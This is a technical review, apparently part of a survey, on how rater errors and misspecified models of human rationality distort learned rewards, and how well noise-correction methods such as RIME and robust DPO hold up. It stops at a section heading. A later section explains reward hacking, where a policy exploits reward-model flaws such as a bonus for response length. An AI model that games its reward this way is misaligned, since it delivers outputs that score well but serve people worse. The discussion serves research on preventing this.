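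The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended not to allow for gravity and to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the group and treated it as the true human behaviour, then mixed it with a near-optimal policy to create increasingly accurate models of that behaviour. The error in the learned reward shrank as the models became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

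That is encouraging, but the program had to infer only one number in each experiment, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. The models of the human players also improved along a straight line towards the truth. A researcher who corrects one bias but not another may not follow such a line, and may remove a bias that had been offsetting the other.

### What it takes to apply the bound to comparisons

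The negative result depends on a continuous range of actions. A preference query has only a few possible answers, so it cannot have a spike a trillionth wide. But small errors in the response model can still greatly distort the learned reward on easy pairs. Suppose the rater picks the better clip 99% of the time because of slips, while the response model gives that choice a probability of 99.99%. The divergence is only 0.04, yet the program learns a reward gap of 4.6 when the true gap is 9.2.

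The positive result has the same problem. For a Bradley-Terry rater with β = 1, the curvature with respect to the reward gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better clip. At a gap of 2, this is 0.105, so the factor 2/c is 19. The factor rises to about 300 at a gap of 5 and about 44,000 at a gap of 10. The bound is therefore informative only if the program keeps the gaps small.

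The pairs must also be varied. One answer about speed gives no information about the reward for smoothness, so the curve is flat in that direction. Only the average over many different pairs can bend in every direction. If a change in the reward, such as adding a constant to every total, affects no answer, the program has to fix its value by convention.

The hardest requirement is that the real rater must also meet the condition, and a rater with a constant flip rate does not. At ε = 0.2, the probability of a wrong answer never falls below 20%, so its logarithm levels off as the gap grows instead of continuing to curve downwards. The condition already fails at a gap of 2. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the example at the start of this section. The distortion there is still moderate, so failing the condition doesn't necessarily make the learned reward bad.

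### Which models tolerate which mistakes

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a much less optimistic conclusion about demonstrations. They assume unlimited data and apply two exact tests to the learned reward. The weaker test requires it to make the same policies optimal as the true reward does, and the stricter one also requires it to rank all other policies in the same order.

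The analysis covers three models. The first assumes that people always act optimally. The second is Boltzmann rationality, applied to single actions and the reward each leads to if every later choice is optimal. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people trade off reward against keeping their actions as random as possible.

| Assumed model | Mistakes tolerated if only the best policy matters | Mistakes tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
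|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action is possible and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The second row explains much of the success of noisy-rational models. The program will find the best policy for almost any curve of error rates, as long as the person chooses the best action in each situation more often than any other. But its ranking of the other policies is reliable only if the errors have exactly the assumed form. That ranking matters if the agent can't carry out the best policy, perhaps because it is less skilled than the person or because a penalty keeps it close to a reference model.

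None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor. The reason is that demonstrations leave part of the reward undetermined. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. With the discount applied, these terms cancel along the route and leave only −Φ(start), which is the same for every route from the same start. Φ therefore doesn't change the person's behaviour, so it cannot be identified from demonstrations, however many there are.

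This is harmless if the program uses the right γ. If it assumes γ₁ but the true factor is γ₂, the terms no longer cancel, and each arrival in a state s′ adds an error of (γ₁ − γ₂) · Φ(s′). For example, if the program assumes 0.9, the true factor is 0.99, and the learned reward includes a Φ of 100 for some state, each arrival in that state adds a false penalty of 9 points. Since Φ has no upper limit, this penalty can outweigh everything the person cares about.

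Wrong assumptions about the environment do harm in a similar way. If the program assigns equal probability to an action's two outcomes, it can add 10 points to one and subtract 10 from the other without changing the average reward it calculates for the action. If the true odds are 60:40, this change makes the action look 2 points better or worse than it is. Skalse and Abate prove that these problems affect any model in which such changes to the reward leave behaviour the same, which includes most natural models.

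Exact tests are severe because a reward fails them if it gets even one unimportant choice wrong. The 2023 paper concedes that an almost correct discount factor would presumably give almost the same best policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore replaces the tests with a distance between rewards. To calculate it, Skalse and Abate remove the differences that can't affect behaviour, rescale both rewards to the same size, and measure how far apart they are on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They still conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

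They also criticise the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 can produce a reward that is far from the original by that measure, even though both rank policies the same way. A very small reward and its negative are close together, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

The two groups disagree less than it seems. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, because they regard ambiguity as a separate problem. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, ambiguity turns a small mistake about the discount into a large error in the learned reward. A program that only has to infer the value of one goal, as in the grid worlds, cannot add an arbitrary Φ. The 2023 paper notes that its negative results may not hold if the reward is known to belong to a restricted set. Those results are more relevant to a large neural network, which can represent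 a vast range of rewards, although training may favour rewards without extreme values.

Comparisons can remove some of this ambiguity. Adding Φ changes a clip's total reward by an amount that depends on where the clip starts and ends, so if raters judge clips by total reward, comparing sufficiently varied clips reveals Φ. If they judge by regret, adding Φ doesn't affect their answers, and the ambiguity remains. A wrong discount can also do harm when there is no ambiguity, as when the program wrongly assumed that a rater undervalued early rewards.

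### Irrational behaviour that helps, if the program understands it

A person's biases can help a program infer the person's reward if the program accounts for them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, too confident of their control over events, averse to losses, or influenced mainly by the most intense moment of an experience. The program used each simulated person's actions to calculate the probability of each candidate reward. They scored it by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward.

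Their driving simulation shows how bias can help a program learn the reward. A driver approaches two cars and has one of four possible rewards, which differ in the weight they give to speed. A far-sighted driver merges between the cars in all four cases, so the program learns almost nothing. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake by going off the road if the reward gives speed a lot of weight, and merges if it doesn't. Guessing among the four rewards gives a log-loss of 1.39. With drivers who planned 7, 5 and 3 steps ahead, the log-loss was 1.38, 0.82 and 0.69. The last figure corresponds to a probability of about 50% for the true reward, compared with 25% for a guess.

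In 20 small random environments, every type of bias except loss aversion gave better results than perfect rationality at some strength, if the program observed enough actions. These results assume that the program knows the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the program treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10, the log-loss rose sharply and could be higher than if the program had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess.

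A program that becomes 99% sure of the wrong reward does much worse than one that guesses evenly among four, with a log-loss of at least 4.6 rather than 1.39. Chan and colleagues give the example of a person who walks to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one farther away. A program that assumes the person considered both will infer that the distant reward isn't much better.

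A roughly correct model of the bias often did much better than an assumption of Boltzmann rationality. This held when the program was given the type of bias but not its strength, and when it modeled one kind of short-sightedness as another (a low discount factor and a fixed number of planning steps). These results come from simulations with exact calculations, mostly in tiny environments. They show what a good model could achieve, but not how to build one.

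### Overestimating the rater

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the noisy-rational model. They keep the model and adjust only β. In a calibration phase, they give the person a known reward to pursue and fit β to the person's answers or demonstrations. They then use this β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

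When the simulated people really were Boltzmann-rational, a fitted β worked about as well as the true one and much better than the default of 1 for people who made many errors. Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. To see why, return to the program that didn't know whether a rater cared about speed or smoothness, and suppose the rater gives a wrong answer about the pair with a reward gap of 2. The odds that the program then assigns to the wrong explanation are exp(2β) to 1:

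| Assumed β | Odds for the wrong explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 403 to 1 |

At β = 0.3, the true explanation moves slightly ahead once there is one more correct answer than wrong ones. The same is true at β = 3, but until then the program is almost certain of something false, and five pieces of feedback may not include enough correct answers to change that.

The case for erring on the low side when setting β rests mainly on Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, because their proof that underestimating β is safe with a perfect rater has a gap. The proof relies on the true reward fitting the rater's answers best whatever β the program uses. But suppose the true reward puts the better clip 1 point ahead and another candidate puts it 5 points ahead. At any positive, finite β, the second candidate makes a correct answer more probable, so it fits better.

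Their findings also depend on the reward having a fixed scale. The researchers compare 1,000 candidate rewards, and the program can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling them, as the reward network of Christiano and colleagues can. Overestimating β is a greater risk if the program limits the size of the reward, uses fixed candidates, or mixes feedback from several sources that each need their own β.

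Next, they fitted β to demonstrations from biased people. This improved on the default for short-sighted people and for those who judged an experience by its most intense moment, though a program given the true bias often did much better. Fitting β made almost no difference for overoptimistic or pessimistic people, partly because their best-fitting β varied considerably between rewards. A value from the calibration phase therefore didn't suit the reward that the program had to infer.

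In a small user study, seven people gave demonstrations and comparisons on a grid, with controls that slipped to make demonstrations hard. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but not from comparisons, where people were already close to perfect. Fitting β helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, because the program learned to favor comparisons.

### How both findings can hold

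Chan and colleagues set β to 10 for everyone instead of fitting it, which is the overestimate that Ghosal and colleagues warn against. So some of the harm Chan and colleagues found probably comes from overconfidence rather than from the shape of the noisy-rational model. A program with a fitted β would have given less weight to behaviour it couldn't explain. In the extreme case, β would fall to zero and the program would keep its initial guess.

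But the program can't learn from a fitted β which way a person is biased. In the earlier example, with totals of 3 and 1, a rater with β = 1 picks the better clip 88% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 27% of the time when the camera angle hides a stumble. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the better clip wins 57% of the time overall, and the best single value of β is 0.15. That is too low for the ordinary pairs, so the program gives good answers too little weight. For the pairs with a hidden stumble, the right value would be −0.5. The lower β makes the program more cautious, but with enough answers it will still conclude that stumbles are harmless.

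A fitted β works well for biases that resemble extra noise, but errors that consistently favor one kind of answer need a model of the specific bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a compromise for language models. It lowers β according to how much a cognitive bias is likely to have affected each comparison, which reduces that comparison's influence on the reward model. In the stumble example, β would stay near 1 on ordinary pairs and near 0 on the affected ones, if the program could tell them apart. The misleading answers would then get almost no weight, and the program would not need to model exactly how they mislead.

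### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

It would be better still to learn the reward and the biases together from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Suppose that we see someone choose A over B. Two explanations fit equally well:

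- A is worth 1, B is worth 0, and the person picks the option with the higher reward.
- A is worth −1, B is worth 0, and the person picks the option with the lower reward.

More observations don't help, because the second explanation predicts the same action as the first in every situation. Any reward fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. An agent that has to act on the person's true reward therefore can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

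Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the second one, even if it seems perverse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Another explanation, that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, is probably simpler than the truth, since a realistic account has to say how strong each bias is and when it applies.

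The last step is a conjecture, and the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, which has no agreed definition. But the point about minus signs requires little theory, and it applies directly to comparisons, as the signed trust weights of Hosseini and colleagues showed. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) considers crowdworkers whose β can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and tries to estimate β and the rewards together. Such a method also needs an assumption from outside the data, for example that most workers are trying to answer correctly.

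Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Most people would readily accept that one, which rules out the reversed explanation but doesn't settle subtler questions, such as whether a rater fails to notice stumbles or doesn't mind them.

Pairwise answers can also hide differences between people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports a result by Qin and colleagues that such answers can't identify hidden types of rater, while rankings of three or more responses can. For example, suppose that in one population half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations, so a program that pools answers about pairs can't distinguish them. But everybody's second choice, which may be a good compromise, is B in the first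 population and A in the second.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a program can learn about a person's biases under modest assumptions. They assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the program is given the person's reward on some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. When some rewards are given, a neural network first learns to predict the person's actions from the reward and the layout of the task. The program then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that make the network reproduce the person's behaviour on the remaining tasks.

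The simulated people moved around a grid, and some were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by small rewards on the way to large ones. Learning their biases could lead to more accurate inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the learning method used a neural network that planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain from learning the biases. A program that planned exactly but assumed a slightly wrong model of rationality did better, even when the learned version had access to some true rewards.

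This is evidence against one 2019 method for learning biases, and better neural planners could change the result. The obstacle may also be smaller for comparisons. If raters judge what they see in a clip, the network only has to predict which of two clips a person will pick, not imitate their planning. Learning the biases would still require some raters whose true reward is known, as in the delivery-van experiments and the calibration phase of Ghosal and colleagues. It would also require assuming that people judge the same way when they pursue their own goals.

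## Whether correction methods survive errors that are not random

Correction methods such as RIME and robust DPO do well in tests where a program reverses some answers at random. Real raters make more errors on some pairs than on others, and some of their errors are biased in one direction, so these results may not hold for human answers.

### Why most tests flip labels at random

To score a correction method, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and nobody knows this for real answers. If researchers start with answers they trust and reverse 20% of them, they know where every error is, control the error rate, and can test the result on untouched answers. Pan and colleagues did this with SelectiveRM, using the three data sets in which an automatic check had flagged the fewest labels. Choosing data this way makes the data most likely to contain natural errors the least likely to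 appear in a test.

Robotics researchers also test robustness with artificial errors. Yang and colleagues had human answers that contradicted the built-in reward more than half the time, but they tested robustness by adding synthetic errors on a different task. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, train a few robot policies for groups of users with similar preferences and also test robustness with injected noise. For language models, *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which introduced robust DPO, assumes that answers flip at a known rate.

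Random flips leave out errors that support one another, as when raters misjudge every pair of a certain kind.

### Errors that depend on the clips

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when errors do follow a pattern. They start with an error-free teacher and give each pair its own flip probability, N:

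P(rater prefers A to B) = T(A) · [1 − N(A, B)] + T(B) · N(A, B)

T(A) is 1 if A has the higher true reward and 0 otherwise, and T(B) is the reverse. If N is the same for every pair, this is the usual uniform flip rate. Li and colleagues call the noise feature-dependent if N varies with features of the clips. They simulated several types:

| Type | Pairs that the teacher tends to get wrong |
|---|---|
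| Distance | The clips have similar states and actions |
| VAE | The clips look similar after a neural network compresses them |
| Magnitude | The clips differ in the size of some feature, such as the force at the robot's joints |
| Margin | The current reward model predicts nearly equal rewards |
| Hybrid | A weighted score combines margin with distance, VAE or magnitude |
| Adversarial | The wrong answer fits the current reward model well |

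Making adversarial errors requires knowing both the correct answer and the reward model, so Li and colleagues describe them as hypothetical. They included these errors to attack RIME, which looks for answers that disagree with its reward model.

Some of the other error types are also harsher than ordinary confusion. With margin errors, the teacher answers every selected pair wrongly, whereas a person who couldn't tell the clips apart would guess and be right half the time. To reach a 40% error rate by guessing, a rater would have to find 80% of the pairs indistinguishable.

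### What happened to RIME

The main tests used three simulated robots (Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped) and three robot-arm tasks (Hammer, Sweep Into and Button Press), with error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The table shows some of RIME's returns, averaged over five runs.

| Errors | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | Button Press, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
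| Uniform | 652 | 309 | 848 | 120 | 1,238 |
| Distance | 585 | 270 | 777 | 360 | 548 |
| Magnitude | 642 | 114 | 905 | 271 | 2,907 |
| Margin | 550 | 2 | 918 | 113 | 68 |
| Distance hybrid | 562 | 0.04 | 762 | 170 | 362 |
| Adversarial | 565 | 26 | 898 | 217 | 398 |

The most striking result is on HalfCheetah, where RIME still learned something with 40% uniform flips but nothing with the same rate of distance-hybrid errors. The failure is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation across the five failed runs was only 0.08.

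Structured errors were sometimes less harmful than uniform flips. On Walker, they led to a higher return in 21 of 32 comparisons. Magnitude errors were much easier to handle than uniform flips on all three robot-arm tasks at the 40% rate. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect these errors because they all occur on pairs with large feature values. Another reason may be that the flip probability in their formula for magnitude errors depends on the order of the two clips, for example two-thirds in one order and one-third in the other. A reward model that scores each clip separately can't learn a pattern that depends on order, so these errors may be closer to random flips than they seem.

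Across all error rates, the average return was lower with structured errors than with uniform ones in 65 of 96 comparisons on the three simulated robots and 49 of 60 on the robot arm. The researchers counted 47 for the robot arm. These totals somewhat overstate the evidence. Every structured type on a given task and at a given rate is compared with the same five uniform runs, so one lucky set of runs can make up to eight types look worse. On Sweep Into, the return with uniform flips rose from 1,331 at a 20% rate to 1,718 at 30%, which shows how much luck can matter.

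A hybrid gave the lowest return in 10 of the 12 combinations of robot and error rate. However, Li and colleagues tried several weights for the magnitude hybrid and picked one for each combination, apparently the most damaging. Without the magnitude hybrid, the count falls to 7.

### Why some errors are harmless and others escape

A wrong answer does little harm if the two clips are almost equally good. Li and colleagues use this to explain why, on Walker at a 40% error rate, the return was three times as high with distance errors as with uniform flips. But clips that look alike don't always have similar rewards. A robot gripper that presses a button and one that stops just short of it are in almost the same position, but only the first completes the task. On the robot arm, distance errors did more harm than uniform flips in 10 of 12 comparisons.

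The harm also depends on what the reward model already predicts. RIME treats answers with a low loss as correct and reverses those with a loss above 6.9. Suppose the model correctly puts clip A 8 points ahead of clip B. If a random flip records B as the winner, the loss is 8, and RIME reverses the answer. Now suppose the model predicts a gap of only 0.1 although the true gap is 5. The correct answer has a loss of 0.64 and the wrong one 0.74, so RIME can barely tell them apart. The model could have learned a lot from this pair, but the wrong answer pushes its prediction in the wrong direction.

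The filter can do even worse if the model is already mistaken. Suppose the model scores B 4 points above A when A is better. A wrong answer then has a loss of only 0.02, so RIME keeps it. The correct answer would have a loss of 4.02, and RIME might leave it out.

This helps to explain why the same type of error can be harmless on one task and very harmful on another. If the reward model is mostly accurate, the pairs it scores as close really are close, and margin errors do little harm. A wrong answer also matches the model's prediction on few pairs, so adversarial errors fall mainly on close pairs too. On Walker, both types of error usually gave higher returns than uniform flips. If the model is inaccurate, both types prevent training from correcting it, which may be what happened on HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between the effects of the two types, which fits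 this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Real raters can't see the reward model's predictions. Li and colleagues argue that pairs hard for the model are often hard for people too, but early in training the model's predictions may be uncertain even for pairs that anyone would find easy. They leave testing how often people make such errors to future work.

### Is a method without a filter safer?

Li and colleagues also tested three algorithms that have no mechanism for detecting errors. PEBBLE is the algorithm RIME builds on. SURF adds training labels generated by its own reward model, and RUNE rewards the agent for exploring where its reward estimates are uncertain. SURF often performed worst, perhaps because its generated labels multiplied the teacher's errors, and RUNE tended to be the most stable.

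According to Li and colleagues, RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. These figures are less bad for RIME than they sound, because four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time. The average final returns that Li and colleagues publish also give lower figures of 81%, 50% and 28%, respectively.

A direct comparison with PEBBLE is a better test of whether RIME's gains carry over. From the published returns, we can count how often RIME scored higher:

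| Tasks | Uniform flips | Structured errors |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped | 8 of 12 (67%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Robot arm | 12 of 12 (100%) | 39 of 48 (81%) |

The structured errors here exclude the adversarial type, which the researchers did not test on PEBBLE. RIME kept most of its advantage on average, but it did far worse than PEBBLE in some cases. On HalfCheetah with 40% distance-hybrid errors, PEBBLE's return was 280, close to its 234 with uniform flips, while RIME's was zero. On Hammer with 20% distance-hybrid errors, PEBBLE scored 2,129 and RIME 954, although RIME had been well ahead with uniform flips. A filter such as RIME's can therefore cause complete failure under errors that would otherwise be tolerable, and no one can predict when without knowing what kind of errors the raters make.

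Correction works much better when the kind of error is known. In a further test on Walker, the teacher made errors when comparing similar clips, and Li and colleagues gave those comparisons less weight or ignored them. When they also knew the error rate and discarded that share of the answers, starting with those most likely to be wrong, this consistently beat RIME alone. When they didn't know the rate and discarded half the answers, it still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that few projects know in advance which pairs their raters will get wrong. If similar clips are the problem, a designer could also avoid asking about them.

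### Language models as erring raters

Simulated errors follow a formula that researchers choose. To get errors that nobody designed, Li and colleagues used vision-language models, which process both images and text, as raters. They asked three versions of Qwen 2.5 VL (7, 32 and 72 billion parameters) which of two images was closer to the goal, and dropped the pair if the model was unsure. The tasks included CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Soccer, where a robot arm moves a ball into a goal. Higher returns are better, and in CartPole the best returns are closest to zero.

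| Task and model | Wrong answers | Return, model's answers | Return, uniform flips at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The agent learned to balance the pole in CartPole from the smallest model's answers, even though that model was wrong on almost half of the pairs. It did not learn to do so when labels were flipped uniformly at random at the same rate. Li and colleagues explain that most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images, such as a pole leaning slightly left and one leaning right by about the same angle. The reward model could still learn from the other pairs that a fallen pole is bad.

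This example shows why an error rate alone is a poor measure of harm. The explanation may be incomplete, though. If the model's answers were random for pairs of similar images and correct for all other pairs, about 92% of the pairs would have to be similar to produce an error rate of 46%. The model may instead have been consistently wrong on some similar pairs, or made some errors on easy ones.

The larger models don't repeat the pattern. On CartPole, the 32B model's answers led to a much lower return than uniform flips at the same rate. Li and colleagues ran the larger models with only one random seed, so these differences could be due to chance. In Soccer, the agent never learned to complete the task with either the models' answers or uniform flips, so that test can't show which kind of error is worse. Some of the Soccer errors were clear misjudgements. In one pair, the ball was already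 in the goal, but the model treated it as out of view.

### Corrected losses on language-model data

For language models, several groups have tested correction methods on errors that vary with the text. In the broadest study, CleanRM, Pan and colleagues compared 20 existing methods on ratings of single responses, with a separate error rate for each response. All 20 beat plain training on all three data sets, so correction can help with at least some non-uniform error rates, but the gains varied widely. On HelpSteer, a method called F-Correction reached an R² of only −0.10, worse than always predicting the average rating. Three methods with access to checked ratings scored between 0.08 and 0.12. NDX, which had no checked ratings but allows error rates to vary between examples, scored 0.26. A suitable model of the errors may therefore matter more than a few checked ratings.

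Systematic errors can also be harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded comparisons and tested the effect of altering the grades. With 25% random errors, the average score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.804. Shifting every grade consistently gave a score of 0.846, but shifting only 75% of the grades gave 0.808, perhaps because this made the scale inconsistent.

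All these errors are still artificial. Results on data without added flips can indicate whether the methods help with natural errors, but most of them come from papers that propose a method of their own. *ROPO* (2024) reports that, without artificial noise, its method, which tries to reduce the share of wrong labels during training, beat plain DPO by 16% on summaries and 5.6% on another data set. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that its method, Dr. DPO, predicted 66.2% of preferences correctly, compared with 63.6% for DPO and 63.5% for conservative DPO. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) considers errors that depend on content and come from several sources, but it too compares its own method with DPO and the standard corrections.

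The results for rival methods are more trustworthy, because the researchers have no reason to favour one rival over another. Xu and colleagues tested three that they did not invent, using Pythia-1B, and their win rates show a clear contrast:

| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | HH_Golden, no added flips | HH_Golden, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 67.0% | 56.4% | 87.0% | 30.0% |
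| Conservative DPO | 66.7% | 66.1% | 88.4% | 62.3% |
| Robust DPO | 65.6% | 54.9% | 77.3% | 53.6% |
| ROPO | 66.8% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 54.3% |

When the added flips depended on the pair, most of the corrections helped, some of them a great deal. With no added flips, none of them improved on plain DPO by more than about 1 point, and two did much worse on HH_Golden. ROPO did not show the large advantage here that it had in its own tests.

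In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for separate reward models. They trained two small language models on 40,000 or 400,000 preferences with no added flips. Label smoothing changed accuracy on held-out preferences by between −0.6 and +0.2 points compared with plain Bradley-Terry. On RewardBench, it raised the score by 0.9 to 2.4 points in three of the four comparisons and lowered it by 3.4 points in the fourth. Averaging several reward models raised held-out accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. This small gain could come from less overfitting as easily as from resistance to wrong answers.

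Despite these results, corrections may still help on human answers. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, and plain DPO already predicts 99% of the HH_Golden test preferences, so both data sets may contain few natural errors to correct. Held-out answers also share the training answers' faults, so if raters consistently favour long responses, a method that removes this bias will appear less accurate. R3M's gains of about 4 points on people's unaltered answers are more encouraging, but they come from its own developers.

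None of these studies tests several correction methods on a large set of human answers with independently identified errors. Such a test would need either people answering naturally in a task where the true reward is known, as in the delivery-van experiments, or experts answering a random sample of the same questions without seeing the original answers. It would also need researchers who have no method of their own in the comparison.

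## What an agent does with a reward learned from mistaken answers

Errors in a learned reward do harm only when they change what the agent does. Many never do, and an agent that allows for error when it plans can avoid some of the harm from the rest. But an agent that searches hard for high reward may find the few behaviours that the reward model scores far too highly. The outcome depends largely on how widely the agent searches and how reliable it assumes the rater to be.

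### When an answer is worth having

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions, A and B. The right one earns 10 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and the agent is 70% sure that A is right. If it acts at once, it picks A and earns 7 points on average. If it first asks a rater who is right 90% of the time, it should follow the answer even when the answer is B, because the rater is more likely to pick B correctly (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27) than by mistake (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). Following the rater earns 9 points on average, so asking first adds 2 points.

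With a rater who is right 60% of the time, an answer of B still leaves A more likely (0.28 against 0.18). The agent picks A whatever the rater says, so the answer is worth nothing. The same is true of any single answer from a rater whose accuracy is between 30% and 70%. Below 30%, the agent could gain by doing the opposite of what the rater says, if it knew how unreliable the rater was.

Suppose the agent believes that the 60% rater is right 95% of the time. It follows every answer and earns 6 points, less than it would have earned without asking. The opposite mistake is safer. An agent that treats a 90% rater as a 60% rater misses out on 2 points but still earns 7. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they set the rationality parameter too high or too low.

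Several weak answers can be more useful than one. If three raters are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, the agent should switch to B when all three choose it, which raises its average to 7.2. But if the raters all watch the same film, in which a stumble is hidden, they may all make the same mistake. An agent that treats their answers as independent then earns only 6.

### Why training finds the errors

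Training compares far more than two behaviours and keeps the ones with the highest learned reward. A behaviour can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its reward, so training selects for both good behaviour and overestimated reward.

Suppose the true rewards of most behaviours follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores all of these correctly. One behaviour in a thousand is a trick that the model scores at 10 but whose true reward is −5. The agent samples some behaviours at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

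| Behaviours sampled | Chance of finding a trick | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |

The learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the agent exploits a particular flaw. The reward model in the example would rank about 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so a test on held-out comparisons would barely reveal the problem.

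Errors of a similar size on every behaviour do less damage. Suppose there are no tricks, but each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 behaviours then has an average score of 4.6 and an average true reward of 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the scores were perfect. The score is double the true reward, but a wider search still raises the true reward. It lowers the true reward only when the largest errors outgrow the real differences between behaviours.

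Duan and colleagues attribute such large errors to inconsistent human labels and the tendency of neural networks to rely on shortcuts, such as a response's length or phrasing. A few wrong answers in favour of long responses might lead the reward model to add a small bonus for length, which a policy can collect repeatedly by writing more. An ordinary reward model also gives a single number with no measure of uncertainty, so the policy is trained on a guess about an unfamiliar response in the same way as on a well-tested score. Duan and colleagues build the reward from many non-negative factors, most of them close to zero, each represented by a probability distribution. They report that this reduces over-optimisation.

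Policy training amplifies the errors a reward model learns from noisy preferences when the policy can exploit those errors. Pan and colleagues state this without the condition, which is too strong as a general rule because scattered errors often leave the best action unchanged.

### Label errors and performance after training

Researchers measure the effect directly by adding errors to the labels, training a policy on the resulting reward and scoring the policy with a measure not used in training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) did this with 15% label noise in the data for a small reward model, scoring the policies by a "gold" reward that stands in for true preferences. All the training algorithms ended with a lower gold reward than without the added noise. The paper's own method, BSPO, which regularises training towards behaviour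 that the data support, still did better than the others.

In a separate experiment from the same paper, people judged the trained models' responses. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the responses had improved after 79 training steps but were much worse after 158, although the learned reward rose throughout. With BSPO, both the human judgments and the learned reward improved. The PPO responses improved and then declined, as in the table, but the experiment did not vary the error rate, so it can't show how much of the decline came from wrong answers.

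Errors of the Bradley-Terry kind seem easier to tolerate. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a simulated rater who followed that formula labelled 300,000 comparisons, and 33.6% of the labels differed from those of an error-free rater. The square-root-logarithmic trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. For noisy labels, the theory guarantees the trend only when there are more comparisons, and the paper suggests that the extra ones are needed to average out the noise. An error rate of one-third is less serious than it sounds because, under this formula, most of the errors fall on close pairs, where they matter least.

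Studies that test only the reward model can miss how mistaken answers affect the agent. *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced half of the training labels with random ones, and the reward model's average score on RewardBench fell only from 0.843 to 0.757, where guessing would score 0.5. But RewardBench uses a fixed set of responses, while training pushes a policy toward new responses that the reward model scores highly.

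The robot experiments by Metcalf and colleagues may show the effect with real people. The agents that learned from the crowd's answers fell behind only after the questions stopped. This may have happened because they kept optimising a reward that nobody was correcting and so had more time to exploit the reward's flaws. The raters' different idea of the task could also explain the result.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits the answers

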